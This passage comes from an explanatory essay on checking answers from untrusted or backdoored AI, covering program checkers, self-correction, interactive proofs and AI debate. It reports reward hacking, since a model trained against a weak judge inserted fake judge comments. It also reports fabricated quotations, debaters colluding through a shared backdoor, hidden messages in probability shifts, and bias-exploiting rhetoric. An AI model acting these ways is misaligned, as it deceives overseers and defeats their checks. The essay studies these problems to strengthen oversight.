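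Ordinary testing gives no such guarantee, because an attacker can defeat it by hiding a signature in a later input. In Freivalds's check, the only randomness is in the list r, which the client draws after the machine returns C. The error bound therefore holds for every A and B, whatever secret the machine contains and even if an attacker has hidden a signature in A and B. If the machine had r before returning C, it could return a wrong matrix that passes the check.

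Passing the check is strong evidence that C is right, but it doesn't show that the machine has no backdoor, because a backdoored machine also passes whenever it returns the right product. The client therefore has to check every product it uses. An attacker with the key can still make the machine return a wrong answer, and a client that rejects it is left without the product.

The check also covers only correctness. Young and Yung's RSA device would pass a check that N is the product of two primes. Similarly, a model can hide a message in its choice among several right answers, and a valid proof that the chosen answer is right doesn't remove the message.

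### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in 1989. A research-grant abstract on Grantome describes program checking as a compromise between two older approaches, proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. A checker gives a precise guarantee, but only about the output it checks.

A checker receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs of its choice. If P is right on every input, the checker must accept P's answer to x. If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If P's answer to x is right but P is wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject it.

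Running P on other inputs can help when an answer is hard to justify directly. Suppose P compares the route maps of two airlines, with the city names removed, and reports that the networks are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, shuffles its cities at random, and runs P to test whether the shuffled map matches the first airline's. If the networks are different, a correct program reports a match exactly when the checker picked the first map. If they are the same, the shuffled map gives no clue about the coin toss, so P's answer agrees with the toss only half the time. If the checker repeats this test 20 times, with a new toss and shuffle each time, a false report has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every round.

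*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies the same reasoning to a person who questions a language model. The person doesn't need to know how the model produced its answer, because whether they accept it depends only on their own checks. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model replies. Asking the model for clarification doesn't meet this condition, although the reply may suggest what to check next.

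In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, each random check has a 1/200 chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to find it 95% of the time, so checking all 200 requirements would be less work. Random checks save work only when a false claim shows up in many of the possible checks. In Freivalds's method, a single wrong entry shows up for at least half of all possible lists r.

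People also make mistakes when they check. If someone carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, the chance that a true claim passes 20 checks could be as low as about 67%, even if the model replies perfectly. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Easier checks can help. In an example with assumed levels of mental effort, five rounds of Freivalds's check on a matrix product met the error targets in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not.

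### Getting right answers from a backdoored program

A checker can reject a wrong answer but can't supply the right one. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described self-correction, a technique for getting right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs.

It works for functions that obey a rule such as f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the client picks a random r, asks the program for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second from the first. For example, suppose f multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The correct value of f(20) is 39, but a backdoor makes the program return 0. If r is 50, the client asks for f(70) and f(50), gets 86 and 47, and subtracts to get 39.

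The program does not receive the trigger, 20. Each number it receives is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, whatever x is. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of attempts involve a wrong answer. The client can repeat the process with new values of r and take the majority result. With five attempts, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000.

This fails if the program can combine the two questions, because it could subtract 50 from 70, recover the 20, and answer the second question incorrectly. Self-correction therefore needs a program that answers each question independently.

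Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, used self-correction to remove backdoors from machine-learning models without detecting them. Their defender can only query the suspect model, not inspect its internals. The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can confirm with labelled examples. It also requires the true answers to follow a known type of rule, and an attacker who tampers with the model can't change those answers.

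One such rule is linear, such as a house price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre and a fixed amount per room. Ordinary self-correction fails here. Subtracting a random house from the one the attacker chose may give a house with a negative number of rooms. Even when the result is a possible house, it depends on the attacker's choice, so the model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that it prices that house correctly.

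Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with the input in question. Each point, taken alone, is a typical random input, so the model is probably accurate on it. The defender runs the model on both points and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the correct output for the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional errors. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of features, n, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take on the order of n labelled examples or more.

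Smoothing can fail because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to every input close to a chosen one. This method succeeds in such cases because it uses random points, and corrupting the model's answers to typical random inputs would spoil its average accuracy, which the defender has checked.

However, the method loses precision because the random points tend to be far from the input in question, so small errors grow when the defender extends the line. The method guarantees an answer within a margin δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. For 50 features, that is a thousandth of δ. The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the margin. A second version uses labelled examples to remove any average bias, provided the noise in those examples is harmless.

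The loss is much greater for more complicated rules. If the rule is a degree-3 polynomial in 100 features, errors can grow by a factor of about 700 million, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender who wants to recover the true answer and can only query the model cannot avoid errors that grow rapidly with the degree.

The defender can replace the whole model when the rule is a yes-or-no function of a few features or a shallow decision tree, and all inputs are equally likely. The defender queries the model to find out which combinations of features matter, then measures their weights from fresh labelled examples. The new model is practically the same whichever accurate model the defender started with, so the attacker's choices don't affect it.

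These methods require structure, meaning that the right answers to different inputs are related. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without any such relationship, querying the model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. They leave open how often real data have a suitable structure. Self-correction offers no obvious way to keep a trigger in a contract away from a language model, because the model's answer to a question about the contract isn't the difference between its answers to two random questions.

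### Interactive proofs and human judgement

An interactive proof lets a verifier check claims it couldn't check alone. The verifier questions a more powerful but untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability. The checker for airline maps is an interactive proof with the program P as the prover.

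Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a prover can, by answering questions, convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation takes far too long for the verifier to repeat. The verifier will very probably reject a false result even if the prover has unlimited computing power, so a secret key gives a dishonest prover no advantage.

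The proof of the theorem rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials. The original computation uses only zeros and ones, but a polynomial also has values at other numbers. A false claim about the computation changes the polynomial at almost all of those numbers, so the verifier can catch a lie by asking about a few random points. This works only if every step of the computation is a known mathematical operation.

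Much of what overseers want to check depends on human judgement. Theorists model the human judge as an oracle, which the prover and verifier can query but not inspect. A lawyer can tell the verifier whether clause 17 of a contract is sound, but the polynomial method also needs values at points that match no clause, such as 17.4. The lawyer can't supply those, so the method doesn't apply to the lawyer's judgements.

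A theorem relativises if it remains true whatever oracle both sides can consult. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that UK AISI's alignment team considers relativisation essential for any interactive proof meant for AI safety.

No interactive proof can efficiently handle every computation that uses an oracle, according to a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all of them. If one clause is bad and the prover lies only about that clause, the verifier can catch the lie only by asking the lawyer about it. A verifier that asks about 50 random clauses will miss it 95% of the time.

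### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The contract example isn't robust, because one changed answer can reverse the result. A computation that checks whether most clauses favour the buyer is robust unless the count is close.

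Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every single judgement isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy doesn't help with the contract, though. With five lawyers per clause there are 5,000 opinions, and changing three opinions on the same clause can still reverse the result. The computation tolerates only two arbitrary changes in 5,000, so ε is 0.04% and the verifier would need thousands of questions, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one lawyer about every clause.

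For robust computations, the protocol works by spot-checking. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It commits to this list so it can't change entries later, then proves that a computation given these answers reaches the claimed result. This proof uses existing methods and requires no human judgement. The verifier then picks entries at random and puts those questions to the real oracle. If the claimed result is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. When ε is 5%, checking 90 random entries exposes a wrong answer about 99% of the time, whether the list has 1,000 entries or a billion.

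To be secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, the verifier in this scheme must do work that grows with the size of the computation, and it must ask more questions if some of the computation's questions depend on earlier answers. A version that requires less work uses a cryptographic hash to commit the prover to its list, so it is secure only against provers that can't break the hash.

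Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that doesn't need robustness and queries the oracle only once. The oracle must then be a low-degree polynomial, which also has values at in-between points, and a lawyer can't judge those. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a single random point almost always exposes a false list of answers. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to convert human judgement.

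### Rewinding the model

A prover that reveals its list one entry at a time could adapt each answer to the questions it has already received. The hash prevents this. Guan and colleagues found another way, which uses no cryptography but requires the verifier to control the computer that runs the prover. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state at any moment and restore it later.

The model first computes its complete list, and the verifier saves the model's state. The verifier then asks for one entry, records the answer, and restores the saved state before asking for the next. The saved state must include any random numbers the model uses, so that each answer can depend only on that state and the current question. The model's answers to all possible questions therefore form a fixed list, as if it had output the whole list at the start.

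The list also contains a record of the whole calculation, encoded with an error-correcting code that spreads any change in the record over many positions. The verifier can then check the calculation by reading a small part of the encoded record. Soundness holds even if the model has unlimited computing power.

A client who restores the program's state between the two questions would also repair self-correction, because the program could not combine the questions to recover the trigger.

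Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that took only six pixels of a picture and judged whether they came from a particular digit. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. The number of judgements ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million), but the verifier needed only about 76 of them at almost every size, and 80 at the largest.

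The verifier needed so few checks because the votes weren't close. In a typical case, about 31% of the answers would have had to change to reverse the result. If 31% of the recorded answers are wrong, the probability that 77 random checks miss all of them is 0.69^77, less than one in a trillion.

For large computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation without a proof. The verifier took less time than running the computation only when it involved more than about seven million judgements, though this threshold would be much lower if each judgement required a person or a large model. Guan and colleagues also did not count the work of saving and restoring the state, whereas restoring a real model requires copying its state each time.

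Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the vote without any prover by sampling about the same number of judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that rewinding is necessary for this task. The protocol becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. The researchers also selected their 50 pictures for robustness, so the results don't show that realistic oversight tasks are robust.

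In the table, d is the number of stages in a computation where questions in each stage can depend on answers from earlier ones.

| Protocol | Provers it is secure against | Approximate number of questions to the oracle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | All | d/ε, ignoring logarithms | A robust computation |
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1/ε | A robust computation |
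| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | Those that can't break the cryptography | 1 | An oracle that is a low-degree polynomial |
| Guan and colleagues | All that the verifier can fully restore | 1/ε | A robust computation and control of the prover's computer |

Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase. The model might write each question to an outside file or send it to another copy of itself. After the verifier restores the model's state, the model could retrieve the earlier questions and adapt its next answer. The verifier therefore has to run the model in a closed environment and restore the whole environment each time.

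A developer can rewind its own model and ensure that nothing carries over from earlier attempts. A customer who uses the model over the internet can restart the same conversation, but can't confirm that the provider kept no record of those attempts. A dishonest provider could use such a record to keep false answers consistent. Rewinding therefore gives the least protection to this customer, whose position is most like that of someone who buys a sealed chip.

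*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that these protocols also treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If lawyers consistently overlook a certain kind of bad clause, a valid proof can lead the verifier to accept a contract full of such clauses. Interactive proofs can make a model's secret key irrelevant to whether its answer is right, but they don't help a judge who can't recognise a good answer.

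### Tasks without checkable structure

The verifier in these protocols has a full description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can describe the computation, for example when judging whether a business plan is sound.

A model can sometimes give an informal argument the structure it lacks, for example by turning a mathematical argument into a formal proof that a proof assistant can check exactly. Someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem means the same as the original claim, because the proof assistant checks only the formal version.

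Splitting other kinds of argument into steps has worked less well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Questioning a model may be useful even without a guarantee. In simulations with difficult exam questions, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* had one language model challenge another's answers. Answers that the challenger accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. In two further tests, the answering model had to defend a wrong answer, and the challenger rejected most of these defences. That success rate applies to those models and questions. Language models acting as judges can favour an answer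 for its length or position, and a model trained to exploit these biases might get many more wrong answers accepted.

Human judges have similar difficulties in consultancy, where a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. When consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than those who heard a debate. In experiments with human consultants, many errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant trying to win has no reason to mention evidence against their answer, and a judge who doesn't know the evidence exists can't ask for it.

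## Whether a debate between two models escapes the limits

Debate gives a second model a reason to mention evidence that a single consultant would leave out. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so a model that spots a flaw in the other's argument gains by pointing it out.

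How much this helps the judge depends on the second model's information and objective. The model may have information about exactly where the flaw is, or only that one exists. It may also have the flaw's location but an incentive not to reveal it.

### An opponent that knows the flaw

A few random checks of the 1,000-clause contract will probably miss its one bad clause. Suppose one model, the proponent, claims the contract is acceptable. If a second model, the opponent, can point out the bad clause, the lawyer only has to judge that clause.

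Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read in such a debate. The proponent writes down the result of every step in a computation, where each step combines two bits into one. The opponent names a step it considers wrong. The judge reads the step's number, then checks its result against its two input bits. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find a wrong step if there is one.

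The opponent can challenge a backdoored model's output without having the key to the backdoor. If a hidden signature makes a bank's model approve an application that breaks the bank's rules, the opponent only has to point to the broken rule.

When a step is too complicated for the judge to check, the debaters can narrow their dispute to a part the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The proponent traces the calculation, and the opponent disputes a single line that calls a software library. After two more exchanges, the debate depends on which version of the library the company uses, which a human can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

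### A flaw that neither side can find

Zooming in works only if the opponent knows which part to challenge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error.

Factoring provides a simple example. Two debaters argue about whether a large number is prime, when it is really the product of two primes, like the N in an RSA key. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that this one is composite. The proponent claims that it is prime anyway. One factor must be smaller than the number's square root, so the proponent splits the range from 2 to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of the claims are true. The opponent has to challenge one interval, which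 the proponent splits into ten smaller ones, and so on.

The opponent can only guess which interval contains the factor, because if it could reliably pick the right one, it could factor the number. It has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly at each level, so its chance of being right at all six levels is one in a million. With q intervals per level and d levels, the chance is 1/q^d. Six levels are enough only for a number of about 12 digits, which any computer can factor immediately. RSA-2048 would take about 308 levels.

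Like a SETUP, the dishonest debater's argument will pass almost every check the judge could feasibly make. But unlike the maker of a SETUP, who knows the secret and benefits from it, the debater doesn't know where its own error is, so searching its weights and notes would not reveal the flaw's location. The case would be closer to kleptography if the proponent had made the number by multiplying two primes, since it would then know the factors and the opponent would not.

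*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers giving the opponent this advantage. The opponent would challenge the proponent to solve a related problem for which the opponent has planted a solution. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two primes of its choosing and ask which interval contains the smaller one. If the proponent can't answer, the judge learns that the proponent's claims about intervals are guesses. So far, the idea works for only some kinds of problem.

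Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring argument to fool a real judge, because the judge could learn that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the proof of a primality test. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, where they could construct dishonest arguments for all the physics questions they were studying and saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones.

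Honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps. A judge who checks steps at random will find that every step of an honest argument is right, and so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. In both cases the other debater says there is an error but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano had already found that saving a copy of the debater after each statement, and questioning the copy later, stops debaters from changing their story. This doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because a debater can be consistent about claims whose truth it doesn't know.

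### Writing out every step

One solution is to forbid zooming in. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, the proponent has to write out its whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The opponent points to one step, and the judge checks it. An honest opponent can find any error by checking each step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a debate in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the task itself, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of questions for the human doesn't grow with the length of the task, because the models predict what a human would say at each step and the human answers only about the disputed one. If human answers vary, the proponent predicts a probability instead, and the two debaters jointly draw a random number to decide which answer to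 use. If the opponent disputes a probability, the judge collects several human answers to check it.

These rules defeat the factoring trick, since a proponent can't write out roughly 10^308 claims about individual numbers. But they also exclude honest arguments that are too long to write out. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps using shortcuts it learned in training, and explaining each shortcut to a human would take another 1,000 steps. The full argument would have a million steps. If the opponent could choose one shortcut and have the proponent explain only that, 2,000 steps would be enough. But the opponent would then have to know which shortcut was wrong, so obfuscated arguments would become possible again.

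### Betting on probabilities

Prover-estimator debate allows examining parts of an argument more closely but gives the opponent an easier job. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, without finding the flaw. The proponent, called the prover, then has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover gives its answer to the question, and the estimator states the probability that the claim under debate is true.
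2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover wins or loses an amount proportional to the difference, depending on whether it bet in the right direction.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the two repeat the bet and the split for that subclaim. The stakes rise each time.
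5. In the last round, a human judgement settles the bet.

In the factoring example, the estimator can treat the number as certainly composite, with a factor in exactly one of the ten intervals and each interval equally likely to be the one. It then gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. The prover has to find an interval where it can predict whether 90% is too high or too low. If it always bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so it gains nothing on average.

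The general proof relies on indistinguishability, which protects a kleptographer from testers, to protect the judge. The estimator's probabilities don't have to be correct as long as the prover can't tell them from the correct ones.

An estimator could also abuse this freedom against an honest prover. If a true claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, a dishonest estimator could give each one a 90% chance of being true and still say that the claim is certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρε when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. In the example with ten subclaims, ρ is 10.

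The theorem has two halves:

- Completeness: if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims in a ρ-stable argument with d levels, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. This holds for all but a small share of questions.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing. This half doesn't require stability.

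A prover that lies about half the questions therefore earns only about half the reward an honest one can, provided η is small enough. This condition is demanding, because with ρ = 4 and six levels the honest reward is about 1/16,000, and η has to be smaller still. The estimator's size grows as 2^(3q)/η², already exceeding 10^17 for ten subclaims, ignoring other factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant and offer the theorem mainly as a guide for designing experiments.

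The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build the estimator. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the probabilities that the prover can distinguish from the truth, but each correction requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential computing time. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds it. Even then, the guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge may get an individual question wrong.

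The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. An earlier preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project later, found and fixed the error.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The proponent splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. If the opponent objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the answers, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, a human judges the remaining subclaim.

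The protocol measures sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. The opponent gives every answer a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this, and it is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate.

The opponent also uses these weights, picking each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the proponent's wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which answers are wrong.

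For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proponent says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a wrong answer about one time in four, so ρ is about 4, although q is 99. If the proponent says 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer could reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

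The opponent catches a false claim over d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the judge has to run on the order of ρ^d debates.

| What the conclusion requires | Subclaims (q) | ρ | ρ^d for six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of papers, with 66 of 99 in favour | 99 | About 4 | About 4,000 |
| A majority of papers, with 50 of 99 in favour | 99 | 50 | 16 billion |
| No factor in any of ten intervals | 10 | 10 | 1 million |
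| All 99 papers in favour | 99 | 99 | 940 billion |

With a limit of ρ = 4, the proponent in the factoring example loses as soon as it presents its ten intervals. Each interval is a sensitive block on its own, because one factor anywhere makes the number composite. Splitting the range in two each time would reduce ρ to 2, but the proponent would then need about 1,024 levels for RSA-2048, and the judge would have to run about 2^1024 debates.

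This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question, not only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas the earlier theorem needs an estimator fitted to the particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each final question is different, a checker must ask at least 0.9ρ^d questions to be right 95% of the time, even if it can see the whole argument and has an honest opponent to help. This count includes the opponent's questions, so the bound is consistent with the case where the opponent already knows the flaw. A better protocol would need some other access to human judgement, comparable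 to reading the code that produces it.

The drawback is that some true arguments lose. If the number in the factoring example really were prime, the argument from ten empty intervals would lose because the judge can't distinguish it from the false version. The proponent would have to use a different argument, such as a primality test. Similarly, a mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 if the proponent presents the steps as separate subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to a proof assistant and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imprecise evidence.

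Models may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims. Safety reviews could be especially hard, since one dangerous component can make a whole system unsafe. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to verify through debate.

### Debaters that share a secret

All these protocols assume that at least one debater plays honestly, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls a strong assumption. If both debaters know about a flaw and prefer to keep it hidden, the judge hears no objection, just as if the opponent had looked for a flaw and found none.

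Two copies of one model seem the most likely to stay silent about each other's errors, because they might share a goal that outweighs winning the debate. A saboteur could also cause this silence without any shared goal, by planting a backdoor in the model that both debaters come from. A trigger in the question would then reach both of them, so the first might give a wrong answer and the second might approve it.

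Rewarding the opponent for finding flaws discourages collusion, at least during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested something similar with one model playing both debaters. They told the first debater to give wrong answers to mathematics questions, and the second to defend those answers when they were wrong and attack them when they were right. At first the second debater often missed obvious errors or conceded to faulty mathematics. As training continued, the first debater learned to ignore its instruction and answered about as accurately as in ordinary debates. The second kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable.

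Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned goal. It also provides little evidence about keyed behaviour, because training cannot penalise the collusion if the trigger never occurs. A developer can insert known errors into debates and check whether the opponent reports them, but a pair that stays silent only after a cryptographic trigger would pass that check. An opponent from another developer is less likely to have the same backdoor. A developer with the weights can also search them for secrets the two copies share.

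Chiesa and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need an honest opponent. Whoever answers the model's questions, such as a lawyer or a laboratory, digitally signs each answer. A single model can then prove that its conclusion follows from genuine answers, and the verifier can check the proof quickly. The method requires a secure hash function and a trustworthy signer who answers every question in the computation. For the contract, the lawyer would have to sign 1,000 judgements, so the method saves the verifier's time but not the lawyer's. It is better suited to questions that can be answered easily with a database or an instrument.

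### Hidden information in a correct debate

A debate can reach the right verdict and still carry a hidden message. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could show that it is, while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. Every statement could be true, and the judge would be right to conclude that the bridge is unsafe.

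They analyse this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where the proponent states a probability for each step. The rules have to tolerate small errors because even an honest debater can only estimate these probabilities. A dishonest debater can shift all of them slightly up or down to signal one bit of information, such as whether maintenance was neglected. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16d), where d, a protocol parameter, is at least 150, the debater's chance of winning barely changes.

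Holland and colleagues prove that the amount of hidden information disclosed over the debate grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds, until the whole message is disclosed. Their result on winning covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after about six million rounds, so this channel is very slow. Debaters who write ordinary prose have far more freedom to choose content, wording and order, and the steganography theorem shows how much a sender with a secret key can hide in such choices.

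Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent object to a persistent shift across many rounds. An opponent that examines a window of W rounds can detect shifts of about 1/(d√W). In their theorem, an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least three times in five, while a debater that shifts its probabilities by this amount wins at most once in 150. Catching shifts of 1/(16d) requires a window of at least 256 rounds, and a longer window means more work for the judge.

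This check works because the shifts all go in the same direction. If a secret key determined which probabilities went up and which went down, the shifts would average out and the check would miss them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list information hidden in the choice of subclaims as an open problem.

Debates can also disclose more than their participants want. Suppose an AI system uses an employee's medical records to decide whether they are fit to work at heights, and the employer wants to verify the conclusion without seeing the records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no form of debate can guarantee this kind of privacy for every computation that relies on outside judgement. If both debaters have the records, the dishonest one can reveal them.

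### Experiments with human judges

In the theorems, human judgement is correct by definition, so only experiments can show whether debate helps people who make mistakes. In studies before 2025, debate helped most consistently when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The copies spoke at the same time because Carro and colleagues had found in 2025 that judges can favour whoever speaks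 second.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individuals who questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups that combined their judgements by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Individuals started below 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin, so some of their apparently large gain could come from losing faith in a false belief without learning which answer was right. Their final score of 57.6% is also a weak basis for approving a safety review. Combining independent judgements helped more, but letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

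Skilled rhetoric can undo some of the benefit of debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the experimenters had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or adding technical jargon or logical fallacies. They did not change the evidence in the stories.

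The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experimenters applied it equally to true and false accusations, so it helped whichever side used it. They couldn't establish an effect for any single technique. They also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks may be smaller. But training a model against human judges would select for whatever worked on them, much as the experimenters' filter selected for what worked on AI judges.

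### Experiments with AI judges

Developers would probably use AI judges for most training, because people are too slow and expensive. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

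Those experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues studied what happens during training, using competition-style mathematics questions with known answers. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. Training used only the judge's verdicts, and the experimenters used the known answers to measure accuracy.

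Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when an opponent criticised each solution.

| Source of the training reward | Highest accuracy |
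|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The opponent learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the experimenters weakened the judge further, the opponent made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the first debater reply undid much of this effect.

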